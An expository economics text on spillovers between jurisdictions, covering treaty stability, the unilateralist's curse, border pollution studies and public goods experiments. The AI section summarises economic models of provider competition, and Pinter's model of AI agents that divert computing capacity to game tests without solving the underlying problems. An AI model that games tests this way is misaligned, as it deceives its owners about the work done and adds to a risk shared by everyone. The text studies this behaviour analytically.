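Wallace Oates turned the case for small units into a theorem in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). If each jurisdiction's public services benefit only its own residents, and a central government could not supply them more cheaply, then letting each jurisdiction choose its own level of service is at least as good as imposing any single level on all of them, because places want different things. A central government that could tailor its services to each place would do no worse than local governments.

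An example with two invented towns shows how much depends on the condition about spillovers. A unit of smoke filtering is worth 2 to the residents of Ashton, a small town, and 6 to those of Barton, a larger one. Filtering x units costs a town x²/2, so each unit costs more than the last. A town that decides alone filters until the next unit costs as much as it is worth to its own residents, which means 2 units in Ashton and 6 in Barton. Some share of each town's filtering may also clean the other town's air. The table gives the towns' combined net benefit if they decide separately and if a central government sets the best single level for both.

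| Share that reaches the other town | Each town decides | One level for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 26 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 36 |
| 1 | 44 | 64 |

Separate decisions do better when nothing crosses the boundary, as Oates proved, but the single level does better once the share of smoke that crosses passes about 0.31. If both towns had valued filtering equally, at 4 a unit, separate decisions would have had no advantage even without spillovers, and the single level would have done better with any spillover. Which arrangement is better therefore depends on how much the towns differ as well as on how much smoke they exchange.

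A town may refuse an arrangement that raises the total. At a share of 0.5, Ashton nets 8 when the towns decide separately and 0 under the single level, while Barton's net benefit rises from 24 to 36. Ashton would veto the central government unless Barton paid it at least 8.

### Bargaining between neighbours

But if Barton is going to pay Ashton anyway, the towns may not need a central government. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that when rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the people affected by a harm will make whatever deal creates the most value between them, whoever held the right at the start. Towns can do the same. At a share of 0.5, the best plan has Ashton filtering 5 units and Barton 7, for a total of 37, which is better than the single level can achieve. Before any payment, Ashton loses 3.5 under this plan and Barton gains 8.5. Any payment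 from Barton to Ashton between 3.5 and 8.5 leaves both towns better off, and both can keep their own governments and their residents' freedom to move.

This is a good reply to the claim that every spillover needs a larger government. But Ashton wants to be paid 8.5, Barton wants to pay 3.5, and each will hide how much it values the deal. Buchanan and Tullock thought that two rational parties would eventually agree, since the gain from a deal remains available until they make one. In their model of two traders, a series of small exchanges works best because each one leaves less to bargain over. Ashton could sell its filtering one unit at a time.

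A third town makes agreement harder, because all three must now consent and each gives less ground when it is only partly to blame if the talks fail. Buchanan and Tullock expected the time and effort needed to reach agreement to keep rising with the number of parties, probably at an increasing rate. In their view, a voluntary deal to remove a spillover is in practice subject to a unanimity rule, since it needs the consent of nearly everyone affected. They thought that in many cases the parties would find such a deal too much effort and put up with the harm.

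Having many parties also causes trouble when the deal can go ahead without some of them. Suppose a factory will fit a filter for 60, and each of ten downwind towns would gain 10 from it. If all ten share the bill, each pays 6 and comes out 4 ahead. If one town stays out, the other nine still gain by buying the filter at 6.67 each, and the town that stayed out comes out 10 ahead. But every town can work this out, and if five stay out, the filter is worth only 50 to the other five, so nobody buys it. A deal that needs only six towns therefore gives each town a chance to free ride. Requiring all ten would prevent that, but any town could then hold out.

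Coase's argument also depends on a settled answer to who owes whom. Two towns in one country can ask a court whether the factory has a right to emit smoke, but two countries may have no court that both accept.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

In these examples, one town's filtering adds to another's. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) that contributions to a public good can combine in other ways. He called the formula for combining them a social composition function, though "aggregation rule" is a plainer name. If three towns make efforts of 2, 5 and 9, the result is 16 when efforts add up, 2 when the smallest effort determines the result, and 9 when the largest does.

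Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link is a round, low-lying island on which each citizen owns a slice of land running to the sea and builds the dike along his own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone. His example of a best shot is a city surrounded by missile batteries, all firing at one incoming nuclear missile. One hit saves the city, so the worse batteries add nothing.

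The aggregation rule determines who has to agree. Greenhouse gases add up, so any group of countries can make some difference by itself, though the rest are tempted to free ride. On the island, a citizen gains little by free riding, because skimping on his dike floods him too. The danger is that each citizen builds only as high as he expects the others to, and one who can't afford a proper dike sets the level of protection for all. The others would have to persuade him, pay him or force him. With a best shot, such as finding a vaccine, one capable actor can succeed without anyone else's consent, although several capable actors may each wait for another to pay for it. Hirshleifer found that voluntary underprovision is less severe with a weakest link than with a sum, and more severe with a best shot.

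### Harms that any one actor can cause

A catastrophe that any one of several actors could trigger resembles the island, since safety depends on the most careless of them. Suppose N actors each have an independent chance p of causing it over some period. All of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that it happens is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten actors at 1 per cent each, this comes to 9.6 per cent. If one of them gives up the dangerous activity, the chance falls to 8.6 per cent. That actor loses whatever it hoped to gain and still faces about nine-tenths of the danger (a residual exposure of about 0.9). With a hundred actors, the chance falls only from 63.4 to 63.0 per cent when one abstains, and residual exposure is above 0.99. In the ten-actor case, an agreement by all to halve their own risk lowers the chance much further, to 4.9 per cent.

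These results depend on the assumption that the risks are independent. If all ten actors rely on the same faulty component, they may fail together or not at all. The total chance is then nearer 1 per cent than 9.6, but one actor achieves even less by abstaining, because the other nine would still fail whenever that actor would have.

The same calculation shows why nobody stops. Suppose each of the ten actors gains 2 from the activity and would lose 100 in the catastrophe. If the other nine go ahead, an actor that joins them adds 0.9 percentage points of risk. Its own expected loss rises by 0.9, which is less than the 2 it gains, so it joins. The same is true for all ten, so each gains 2 but expects to lose 9.6. They would all prefer a ban that bound everyone. People outside the ten carry the same risk without the gain.

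This sort of trouble can arise even among unselfish people. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider people who all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their estimates of what that is. Any one of them can carry out a project, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. If each goes ahead whenever she thinks the project would do good, the most optimistic person determines whether it happens, and she is the one most likely to have overestimated its value.

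Suppose each of five such people has a one in ten chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. The group's chance of getting it wrong then depends on how many of them must agree.

| Rule | A harmful project goes ahead | A useful project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

These rules are points on Buchanan and Tullock's scale of how many must agree. Requiring unanimity has its own version of the curse, because the most pessimistic person then decides. If a mistaken publication would kill millions and a mistaken delay would waste a year, the group should want something close to unanimity. But the group can choose a rule only if it can enforce it. When nobody can stop a person from acting alone, the top row of the table applies, whatever rule the group would have preferred.

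Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore recommend that someone in this position be less ready to act alone than her own judgement suggests, perhaps by going along with the majority. If four competent colleagues have looked at the same evidence and held back, she has reason to think that she is the one who is mistaken. The advice works for people of good will who know about each other, but it doesn't protect against someone who expects to profit from the project.

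### How many countries will stay in a treaty

Countries that share a harm could sign a treaty, but no higher government can make them stay in it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in a treaty if each were free to leave.

Take N identical countries that can each cut pollution. Every unit cut anywhere is worth 1 to every country, so each country's benefit equals the total cut, Q. A country that cuts q units pays q²/2. Acting alone, it stops when the next unit costs it 1, which is at q = 1. If k countries sign a treaty and choose the cuts that are best for the k of them together, a further unit is worth k to the group, so each member cuts k units. The other countries still cut 1 each, and the total is

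Q = k² + (N − k)

For ten countries the results are as follows.

| Members | Total cut | Net benefit to a member | Net benefit to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

A treaty is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. If all ten countries join, each gets 50. A country that leaves gets 81.5, because it saves nearly all its costs and loses only 18 of the shared benefit when the total cut falls from 100 to 82. Countries therefore leave. With four members, a country still does better by leaving, which gives it 15.5, than by staying, which gives it 14. With three, a member gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, and an outsider that joined would drop from 15.5 to 14. The stable treaty therefore has three members.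 It raises the total cut from 10 to 16, whereas full cooperation would raise it to 100.

The result is the same for any number of countries from three upwards. A member of a treaty of size k gets N − k + k²/2 if it stays and N + k² − 3k + 3/2 if it leaves. Staying is at least as good when

(k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0

The condition does not depend on N, and the largest k that satisfies it is 3. With 190 countries, the treaty would still have three members, and the total cut would be 196 out of a possible 36,100.

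A country that leaves this treaty is like the parent in Hirschman's example who left the public schools. For Buchanan and Tullock, the right to leave protected people from bad collective decisions, but in Barrett's model it undermines a good one, because a country that leaves keeps most of the benefit and no longer pays its share of the cost.

A unanimity clause would end the treaty if any country left, but that threat is hard to believe. Once one country has left, the other nine get 41.5 each by keeping the treaty and only 9.5 each by ending it. If countries did believe the threat, each would stay, because it would get 50 by staying and 9.5 by leaving.

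A more serious objection to the number three is that the test assumes a country thinking of leaving expects all the others to stay. If it foresaw that its departure would lead others to leave until only three members were left, it would compare 50 with at most 15.5 and stay. Three is the answer for countries that look one step ahead, and governments sometimes look further. Barrett also found that other assumptions about costs and benefits allow larger stable treaties, but mainly where full cooperation would gain little over no cooperation. The model leaves out trade penalties and payments between countries, which some actual treaties use.

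### Choosing among AI providers

Someone who dislikes how an AI system behaves can usually switch to a rival's, which is easier than changing countries. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, asked whether this freedom could make up for the lack of any provider that truly shares the user's interests. In their model, a user called Alice must choose an action without knowing everything relevant to it. Several providers know things that would help her, but each has its own preferences about what she does. Each commits in advance to a way of conversing, as a company does when it trains and releases a model. Alice examines what they offer and makes the best use of it.

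Their main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to Alice's own. They illustrate it with a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Every system wants the patient to recover, and each also wants the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. No single system is on her side, but if all the relevant companies take part, their biases cancel out in the average. Formally, there must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and every state of the world y

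|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

where Uᵢ is provider i's utility, u is Alice's, and ε is the largest error.

In the simplest version, Alice tests all the systems and then uses only the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, where no provider could gain by changing its system alone, Alice's expected utility is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned provider would give her. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so if the error ε is 0.05, she would lose at most 0.1.

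The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Alice were doing much worse than she would with a perfectly aligned provider. Any provider could then win her over by offering the system that a perfectly aligned one would have built. If none does, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one that would follow. The weighted average of their utilities is therefore at least as high now as it would be after the switch. But that average is almost the same as Alice's own utility, so she can't be doing much worse. Alice doesn't need to know the weights, only to pick the system that serves her best. If she consults all the providers at once, the guarantee needs further conditions on what she could learn from them.

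Some of the assumptions are demanding. Alice must correctly judge how well each system would serve her and draw the right conclusions from its answers, and the providers must find an equilibrium of a very complicated game. The evidence for the averaging assumption is encouraging but limited. Collina and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under 100 rewordings of one prompt, then looked for the combination of ratings closest to those from the original prompt. The best combination had about half the error of the best single rewording. In a test on films, where the target was the average rating by human viewers, the best combination had about a quarter of the error of the best single version. But a plain average of the film ratings did worse than the best single version, so pooling the answers may not find a good combination even when one exists.

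The model leaves out harm to non-users. Only Alice and the providers receive payoffs, which depend on what Alice does and on the state of the world. Suppose the doctor thinks only of her patient, and the best choice for that patient is a strong antibiotic that also breeds resistant bacteria. A provider that is perfectly aligned in the theorem's sense helps her prescribe it. If all the providers cared strongly about resistance, their average would no longer match her aims and her guarantee would weaken, which would be good for everyone else. So the condition that protects the user requires any concern the providers have for outsiders to roughly cancel out.

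*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, adds more users. The users want different things, and providers care about what all of them do. The paper newly assumes that each provider's utility splits into separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's utility is close to some weighted sum of the providers' parts for her. If providers can build a different system for each user, then in every equilibrium each user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information all the providers share.

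The guarantee can fail when each provider must offer everyone the same system, as with a model that anyone can download. Collina and colleagues construct a case with two providers and two users who have identical needs. One provider wants the first user to be well informed, but cares more about keeping the second ignorant. The other provider has the same preferences with the users swapped. Neither can inform one user without informing both, so both providers reveal nothing, and no one gains by changing course alone. The users are free to switch providers, but switching doesn't help them because both systems are equally useless.

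To restore the guarantee, Collina and colleagues need the stronger assumption that each provider's aims are a weighted sum of its users' interests. They also need some further conditions, such as providers being able to reveal everything they know. Even then, a new user can break the guarantee. In one example, a provider fully informs its only user, who gets a utility of 1. When a second user arrives whom the provider would rather not inform, the provider stops informing either of them, and the first user's utility falls to two-thirds. With personalised systems, earlier users keep their guarantees when a new user arrives.

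In this model, one user can therefore suffer because of another only through the design of the system they share. A user's payoff doesn't depend on what other users do with the advice, so it stays the same even if one of them uses the advice to break into her bank account. The model also leaves out people who don't use AI, though they could be robbed just as easily.

### A loss that falls on everyone

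Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, builds the common harm into the model. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, imagines an economy of many small, identical firms. Each gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses part of it for the firm's work and diverts the rest to something the owner doesn't want, such as scoring well on a test without solving the problem behind it. It values both the firm's profit and the test score. Total diversion across all firms, X, raises the probability of an event that destroys part of the economy's output:

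q(X) = 1 − e^(−ξX)

Here ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. The formula is the smooth counterpart of 1 − (1 − p)^N, with the total amount of diversion replacing the number of actors. Pinter cites the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face as an example of how one firm's agents can damage others.

Market prices partly restrain the agents. When they divert more capacity, less AI is left for production, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to it, since they care about profit. The shared risk has the opposite effect. When the loss becomes more likely, firms expect to keep less of their profit, but the test score is worth as much to the agent as before, so diversion becomes more attractive. Together, the two effects can produce several equilibria in the same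 economy. In one of Pinter's examples, agents might divert about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity, depending on how much they expect the others to divert.

Pinter then lets owners choose how much capacity to install. Each takes the level of risk as given, because one small firm has no noticeable effect on it. Together they install too much if there is some diversion and the feedback through risk is not strong enough to become self-sustaining. A small coordinated cut would make people better off. In a numerical example, the market settles on a capacity of 1, while the best level is about 0.86. An owner who cut back alone would give up profit and still face exactly the same risk, so the owner's residual exposure is 1.

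Even within the model, cutting back on AI does not always help. When Pinter divides the economy into two sectors, such as software and consumer devices, more AI in one can reduce diversion in the other. More devices make software scarce and raise its price, which gives agents in the software sector more reason to do useful work. In a numerical example, a small charge on AI capacity in one sector raises welfare, while a charge on the other lowers it. An agreement to restrain AI could therefore do harm if it restrained the wrong sector. The result does not hold if customers can easily substitute one product for the other.

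These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates. To get a rough idea of magnitudes, Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion. Pinter treats this result as exploratory, and an AI system's opinion of how much AI systems misbehave is weak evidence.

In Pinter's model, all households suffer the loss, including workers who had no part in choosing how much AI their employers installed. No firm can produce anything without AI, so nobody lives outside the AI economy. Pinter notes that letting firms produce without AI would make it possible to study whether they adopt it. Such a model would also have to specify how much of the common loss reaches a firm that has refused AI, since its owner's remaining exposure would depend on that.

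## Field studies of pollution, guns and infection at borders

In the example of Ashton and Barton, each town filtered too little smoke because part of the benefit went to the other. It is hard to tell from a map of pollution whether real governments behave like this. Dirty water near a border might mean that officials neglected the people beyond it, but it might also mean that the border runs through a busy valley, or that inspectors put their monitoring stations where they already suspected trouble. The most convincing studies therefore look for a change, such as a border that moves while the river stays where it is.

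### Brazil's new counties

Brazilian districts can break away from their county and form a new one before each mayoral election, and the number of counties rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000 as they did so. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, used these splits to compare pollution at the same point on a river before and after a border moved closer to it. They had 5,989 readings from 372 pairs of upstream and downstream monitoring stations. They measured biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen that microbes use up as they break down organic waste, which is 2 or less in unpolluted water and 300 or more in raw sewage. Counties affect it mainly through zoning, since they decide whether people may settle beside a river without sewers.

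Pollution rose by about 2 per cent for each kilometre closer to the point where the river left the county. The rise seemed to steepen near the border, from 1.4 per cent per kilometre at ten kilometres away to 2.0 per cent at one. Pollution seemed to stop rising just past the border, as expected if the next county protected its own upstream residents, but the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Each extra border between two monitoring stations added about 3 per cent to pollution. The stretches of river in the sample crossed eight borders on average, so eight borders would add nearly 30 per cent in total if each had the same effect.

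The main threat to this inference is that counties don't split at random. A growing district may be more likely to break away, and growth increases sewage whether or not the border changes. Lipscomb and Mobarak allowed for a separate trend at each station. They also ran a version that controlled for the split itself and relied on how far each split had moved the border. In that version an extra border added about 5 per cent, but the effect of distance was no longer statistically significant.

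They then ran the analysis as if the splits had happened earlier than they did. The effect of distance disappeared, as it should have. The check on the number of borders was less reassuring, because the imaginary borders "added" a little over 2 per cent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the 3 per cent estimated for real borders. Pollutants linked to soil erosion provide better support. Zoning can do little to steer them, and they showed no systematic pattern around borders. Satellite images also showed night-time lights growing slightly faster along the stretches that had become the downstream end of a county.

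Splitting a county is a kind of exit, because the people of a district vote to leave the old county and take their land with them. Both halves vote in the referendum, but towns further down the river do not. The split also turns some of the upstream mayor's constituents into outsiders, so the mayor no longer loses votes when their water is dirty. In Brazil, secession made the rivers dirtier, even though it also brought more local spending, some of which probably helped to clean the water. This result runs against Buchanan's hope that a right to secede would make governments behave better. Under Buchanan and Tullock's rule about the size of units, it would be a reason for larger counties.

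Coase would have looked for a bargain instead. Brazil now encourages river basin committees, in which upstream and downstream counties negotiate with each other and with other water users. Lipscomb and Mobarak found that pollution rose less sharply at borders where organisation or politics made negotiation easier. This is encouraging, but the counties that form committees may be those that already get on well.

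### Rivers shared by states and by countries

In the United States, the federal government can authorise a state to run its own water pollution programme. Sigman (2005) compared water quality at the same monitoring stations before and after upstream states gained this authority. A water quality index was 4 per cent lower downstream of an authorised state. According to Lipscomb and Mobarak, the damage downstream came to about $17 million a year. This is small for a country of that size, but it happened inside a federation, where a higher government was supposed to prevent it.

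Sigman followed each station over time, which removed the effect of fixed differences between rivers. This method can't rule out that states sought control just as their industry was expanding. River readings also can't show whether a state issued loose permits, inspected too little or let offenders off.

Countries have no federal government above them, so one would expect them to do worse. An earlier study by Sigman, *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001), compared international and domestic rivers using data from a United Nations network of monitoring stations. The results suggested that free riding could substantially raise pollution in international rivers. But the estimates depended on whether the analysis accounted for each country's usual level of pollution, so some of the apparent free riding may come from differences between countries that share many rivers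 and those that share few.

Countries that trade heavily with each other have more concessions to offer in return for less pollution. Sigman (2002), in *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources*, found some evidence that rivers shared by close trading partners are cleaner, especially outside the European Union. The effect was small, and trade may not be the cause, since countries on good terms may both trade more and pollute each other less.

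A country can also harm its neighbours by taking or holding back water. *Damming the Commons* (Olmstead and Sigman, 2015) modelled the location of major dams around the world and found more of them in areas some distance upstream of a foreign country. The country that builds the dam gets the electricity or irrigation, while the country downstream loses some control over its water. Dams need suitable valleys, which tend to lie upstream regardless of borders, so the finding depends on how well the models account for terrain. Olmstead and Sigman also found some evidence that water treaties and multinational finance reduce the problem, but governments willing to sign a treaty may have been less likely to harm their neighbours anyway.

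### When the order comes from above

China's central government has authority over every province on a river, so it could in principle act as a judge between upstream and downstream provinces. In 2001 it ordered the provinces to reduce pollution. Cai, Chen and Gong (2016), in *Polluting thy neighbor*, studied industry in counties along 24 major rivers between 1998 and 2008. After the order, the county furthest downstream in a province had up to 20 per cent more water-polluting activity than otherwise identical counties.

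Their method, a triple difference, combines three comparisons: before and after 2001, the last county against the others, and polluting industries against cleaner ones. The third comparison removes any extra growth in downstream counties that all industries shared. The estimate would still be biased if something else drew polluting industries in particular to those counties at the same time. The export boom that followed China's entry into the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001 could have done this, although it is not obvious why exporters would prefer the last county before a provincial border.

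If Cai and colleagues are right, a larger government with a poorly designed rule can increase the harm that crosses borders. Each province had to show a reduction in pollution, and one way to do so was to let polluting activity continue where the river would soon carry the waste into the next province. In *Clean air for some*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe a similar effect, with clean-air policies around Beijing raising emissions in neighbouring provinces. However, they simulated trade between industries and regions, so their study shows how this could happen but doesn't measure whether it did.

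Changing officials' incentives may reduce pollution at borders. Kahn, Li and Zhao (2015) studied river pollution at provincial borders after the central government made local officials' promotion depend partly on reducing it. The pollutants that counted towards promotion fell at the borders, while heavy metals, which did not count, stayed as high as before. This contrast makes it less likely that a general decline in industry explains the improvement, though different factories emit different pollutants and some may have been closing anyway. Officials seem to have protected people downstream only to the extent that the promotion criteria required it.

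### Chimneys near the downwind border

American states have accused each other of sending smoke across their borders for more than a century. In 1907 Georgia persuaded the Supreme Court that copper smelters in Tennessee threatened its forests, orchards and people. In *How states make their own air pollution somebody else's problem*, Monogan, Konisky and Woods (2017) describe a test of whether such cases form a pattern. They mapped 16,211 major air polluters in the continental United States and compared them with 20,536 sites that produce hazardous solid waste. Both kinds of site need workers, roads and water, and both are unwelcome to people living nearby, but the wind carries away only the air pollution.

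The air polluters were disproportionately close to the downwind borders of their states. The odds that a site was an air polluter rather than a waste producer were 22.4 per cent lower at the point in the state farthest from such a border than at the border itself. If the two kinds were equally common at the border, there would be about 78 air polluters for every 100 waste producers at the farthest point. Monogan and colleagues found that the pattern was stronger for plants that emit highly toxic substances and in states that used incentives to attract factories, and weaker in states with strong environmental programmes.

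The comparison doesn't show who chose the sites. A state may steer factories towards the border, or a firm may go there because the people who breathe its smoke can't vote against it. Air polluters may also need something the other sites don't, and that need may happen to draw them downwind.

Konisky and Woods examined enforcement near borders in a 2010 study, but the evidence for free riding in enforcement is weaker. Monogan and colleagues report that pollution tends to be higher near state borders, but that there is little sign that states regulate polluters more loosely there. This counts against the idea that inspectors ignore smoke that is about to leave the state. It is still compatible with free riding in where plants are located, because a state that enforces its rules evenly will export more smoke if more of its chimneys stand near the border.

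Power plants allow a closer test, but they also need water, and rivers often serve as borders. Morehouse and Rubin (2021), in *Do polluters use borders and wind to strategically locate?*, found that 57 per cent of coal-fired generating units lay within 5 kilometres of a county border and 25 per cent within 5 kilometres of a state border. Rivers could explain much of that, so they compared how much of the home county lay downwind of a plant with how much lay upwind. If the wind blows from the west, firms that only need water should build by a river on the western border as readily as by one on the eastern border, while firms that want the smoke to leave the county should favour the east.

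The published version of the study, *Downwind and Out* (2026), confirms that coal plants, unlike much cleaner natural gas plants, disproportionately stood where less of their own county or state lay downwind. This difference makes water an unlikely explanation, but coal and gas plants also differ in age and in how they get their fuel, and the test can't separate a firm's choice from a regulator's. In the 2021 draft, the Clean Air Act, which was meant to deal with pollution across state lines, appeared to have little effect on this siting pattern.

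Polluters can also choose when to emit. Sun (2025), in *Go with the Wind*, found that American coal plants emitted more when the wind was blowing their smoke away from air-quality monitors. Sulphur dioxide emissions were 0.8 per cent higher when the wind shifted one standard deviation in that direction. The effect is tiny and the study concerns monitors, not borders, but it suggests that plant operators pay attention to where their smoke is going and who will measure it.

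Much of the pollution would have crossed county and state lines anyway. Morehouse and Rubin calculated that half of coal plants' emissions leave the state within six hours and 99 per cent leave the county. They also cite an estimate by Sergi and colleagues that about 30 per cent of American counties receive 90 per cent of their health damage from emissions in other counties. The council of such a county could shut down every source of emissions it controls and prevent only a tenth of the damage. It can therefore do little to keep a resident who threatens to leave unless the air improves.

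### Guns from the next state

Guns can cross a border even if nobody places a gun shop near it. When American police recover a gun used in a crime, they can ask the federal government to trace it to the state where a dealer first sold it. Knight (2013) used these traces in *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities* to measure the flow of crime guns between each pair of states. Guns tended to move from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, and the flows were larger between nearby states. The largest flow was from Indiana to Illinois. According to Brown University (2011), where Knight works, police in Illinois recovered more than 1,000 guns in 2009 from Indiana, which has relatively weak laws and borders the Chicago area.

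Traces cover only the guns that police recover and choose to trace, so they are not a random sample of the guns criminals have. People also take their guns with them when they move to another state, so some guns would cross state lines even if every state had the same law. These moves alone would not explain why guns go mainly from states with weak laws to states with strict ones.

Knight also found that the share of crimes involving a gun was higher in states exposed to weak laws nearby. The traces are less direct evidence that the imported guns caused these crimes, because a criminal who couldn't get a gun from Indiana might get one somewhere else, and states with weak-law neighbours may differ in other ways that affect crime. Still, the flow itself weakens the protection that a strict law gives. A family that moves from Indiana to Chicago for Illinois's gun laws gets those laws, but lives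 where guns from Indiana are still easy to get.

Unlike the downstream sewage in Brazil, this harm can arise without a government taking advantage of its neighbours. Indiana's legislators may have thought only of Indiana's gun owners. Traffickers carry the guns into Illinois because its strict laws make them worth more there, so those laws make the trade that undermines them more profitable.

### Orders to stay at home

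During the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, American states and counties set their own rules about leaving home. In *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, Holtz, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used location data from tens of millions of phones to track movement in 2,502 counties from 1 March to 18 April 2020. They compared counties that issued orders at different times, and used phone records and Facebook friendships to measure the links between places.

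Holtz and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for travel between counties, a county's order reduced the number of places people visited by 4.0 per cent. Orders in half of the places linked to the county by travel reduced it by a further 2.3 per cent. An analysis that ignored these links put the effect of the county's own order at 6.0 per cent, because it included some of the effect of orders elsewhere.

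Social ties mattered as well as distance. People in a state visited 13 per cent fewer places if all the states linked to it by travel or friendship issued orders. Orders in about 36 per cent of the linked states reduced movement as much as the state's own order. Here the spillover was mostly a benefit, because one governor's caution kept people at home in other states. But a governor who considers only her own residents will undervalue that benefit, as Ashton did.

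Holtz and colleagues also looked at travel between pairs of counties.

| Which county issued an order | Change in travel from the first county to the second |
|---|---|
| Only the first | +0.55% |
| Only the second | −1.2% |
| Both | −0.51% |

The top row shows a small instance of exit, in which some people left a place with strict rules for one without them, if only for an afternoon. The rise was slight and barely statistically significant. But in an epidemic, travellers may carry the infection with them, so the freedom to leave a restriction can endanger both the people they visit and the people they return to.

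Shared fear is the hardest explanation to rule out. People in linked states may have stayed at home because they heard the same alarming news on the same day, not because of each other's orders. Comparing counties on the same dates removes the effect of a panic that affected the whole country equally, but not of one that spread between linked states. To separate people's influence on each other from such causes, Holtz and colleagues used changes in the weather and in the kinds of businesses people visited. If rain keeps people at home in one county and their friends in a dry county also go out less, a likely reason is that the friends were influenced by those who stayed at home.

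On this method, a 3.0 per cent fall in the number of places visited by people's contacts elsewhere led people at home to visit 5.6 per cent fewer places themselves. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size, which is suspiciously large. If every county responded this way to every other, each fall in visits would cause a bigger one until nobody went out.

The study measured movement, not infections or deaths, so it can't show how much illness one state's policy caused in another. Holtz and colleagues put their estimates into a simple model, in which the loss from acting separately grew with the number of states that refused to cooperate and with the strength of the links between them. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, a state may also have to impose stricter and more costly rules to make up for looser ones elsewhere, which burdens its residents even if they never catch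 the disease.

### Where people could have gone

Apart from the phone data, these studies record what reaches a place, not what happens to the people living there. None follows families who moved because of the pollution or the guns, so none measures how much harm moving avoided. Moving probably would have helped with most of these harms. Organic waste breaks down as a river carries it along, and crime guns come mostly from nearby states, so people who move farther away should be less exposed. A family on a dirty stretch of a Brazilian river might only need to move upstream of the sewage outlet.

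To measure the value of exit, researchers would need to know people's exposure before and after they moved, what the move cost them, and who stayed. The people still living beside a polluted river may be those who mind it least, or those who can't afford to live anywhere else. Pollution readings would be the same in either case, but the right to move would be worth very different amounts.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to a global public bad. The pollution studies detect neglect of outsiders mainly by looking for harm concentrated near a border. Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever in a county it is emitted, so a government gains nothing by placing the source near the border. A country's neglect of the rest of the world would show up in how much it emits rather than where.

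The incentive to neglect outsiders should, if anything, be stronger when a harm is global. If the harm falls evenly on everyone, a country with 1 per cent of the world's people bears roughly 1 per cent of it, and the rest falls on outsiders. But the size of the harm matters too. An upstream mayor suffers almost nothing from sewage that leaves the county, while a government that helps to cause a global catastrophe also endangers its own citizens. If the catastrophe is large enough, 1 per cent of it may make the government careful, provided that it believes the danger is real and that its own restraint would make a difference.

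## Laboratory experiments on leaving, neighbouring groups and shared losses

None of the field studies measured how much harm people escaped by moving. In a laboratory, experimenters can set a player's residual exposure anywhere from 0 to 1 and see who leaves, but they have mostly worked at the two ends of that range. They either let players move between groups whose effects stay inside the group, or keep everyone in one group and threaten them all with the same loss. In a few other experiments, one group's choices affect another group, but players cannot move.

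Many of these experiments build on the public goods game. In a typical version, each player gets 20 tokens and decides how many to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group. With 12 players, someone who pays in a token gets back about 0.13 of a token, so each player does best by paying nothing. Yet if all players pay in all their tokens, each ends up with 32 instead of 20.

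### Moving to a group that punishes

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006) used this version with 84 players in seven groups of 12. At the start of each of 30 rounds, every player chose between a community with sanctions and one without. In the community with sanctions, players could reward or punish each other after seeing what everyone had contributed, and each token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target. Everyone also received a further 20 tokens each round, which only players in that community could spend on sanctions. If nobody used sanctions, a player earned 40 tokens when nobody contributed anything and 52 when everyone contributed everything.

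| | With sanctions, round 1 | Without sanctions, round 1 | With sanctions, round 30 | Without sanctions, round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of players | 37% | 63% | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution (of 20) | 13.0 | 7.2 | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings | 39.2 | 44.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 |

Most players at first chose the community without sanctions, and the community with sanctions earned less in the opening rounds. As contributions in the sanctioning community rose, more players joined it. Only about a fifth of its high contributors punished low contributors, but that seems to have been enough to raise contributions. The few players who stayed outside kept most of their tokens but had almost no contributions from others to share. Leaving therefore protected contributors from paying for free riders and gave free riders a reason to start contributing.

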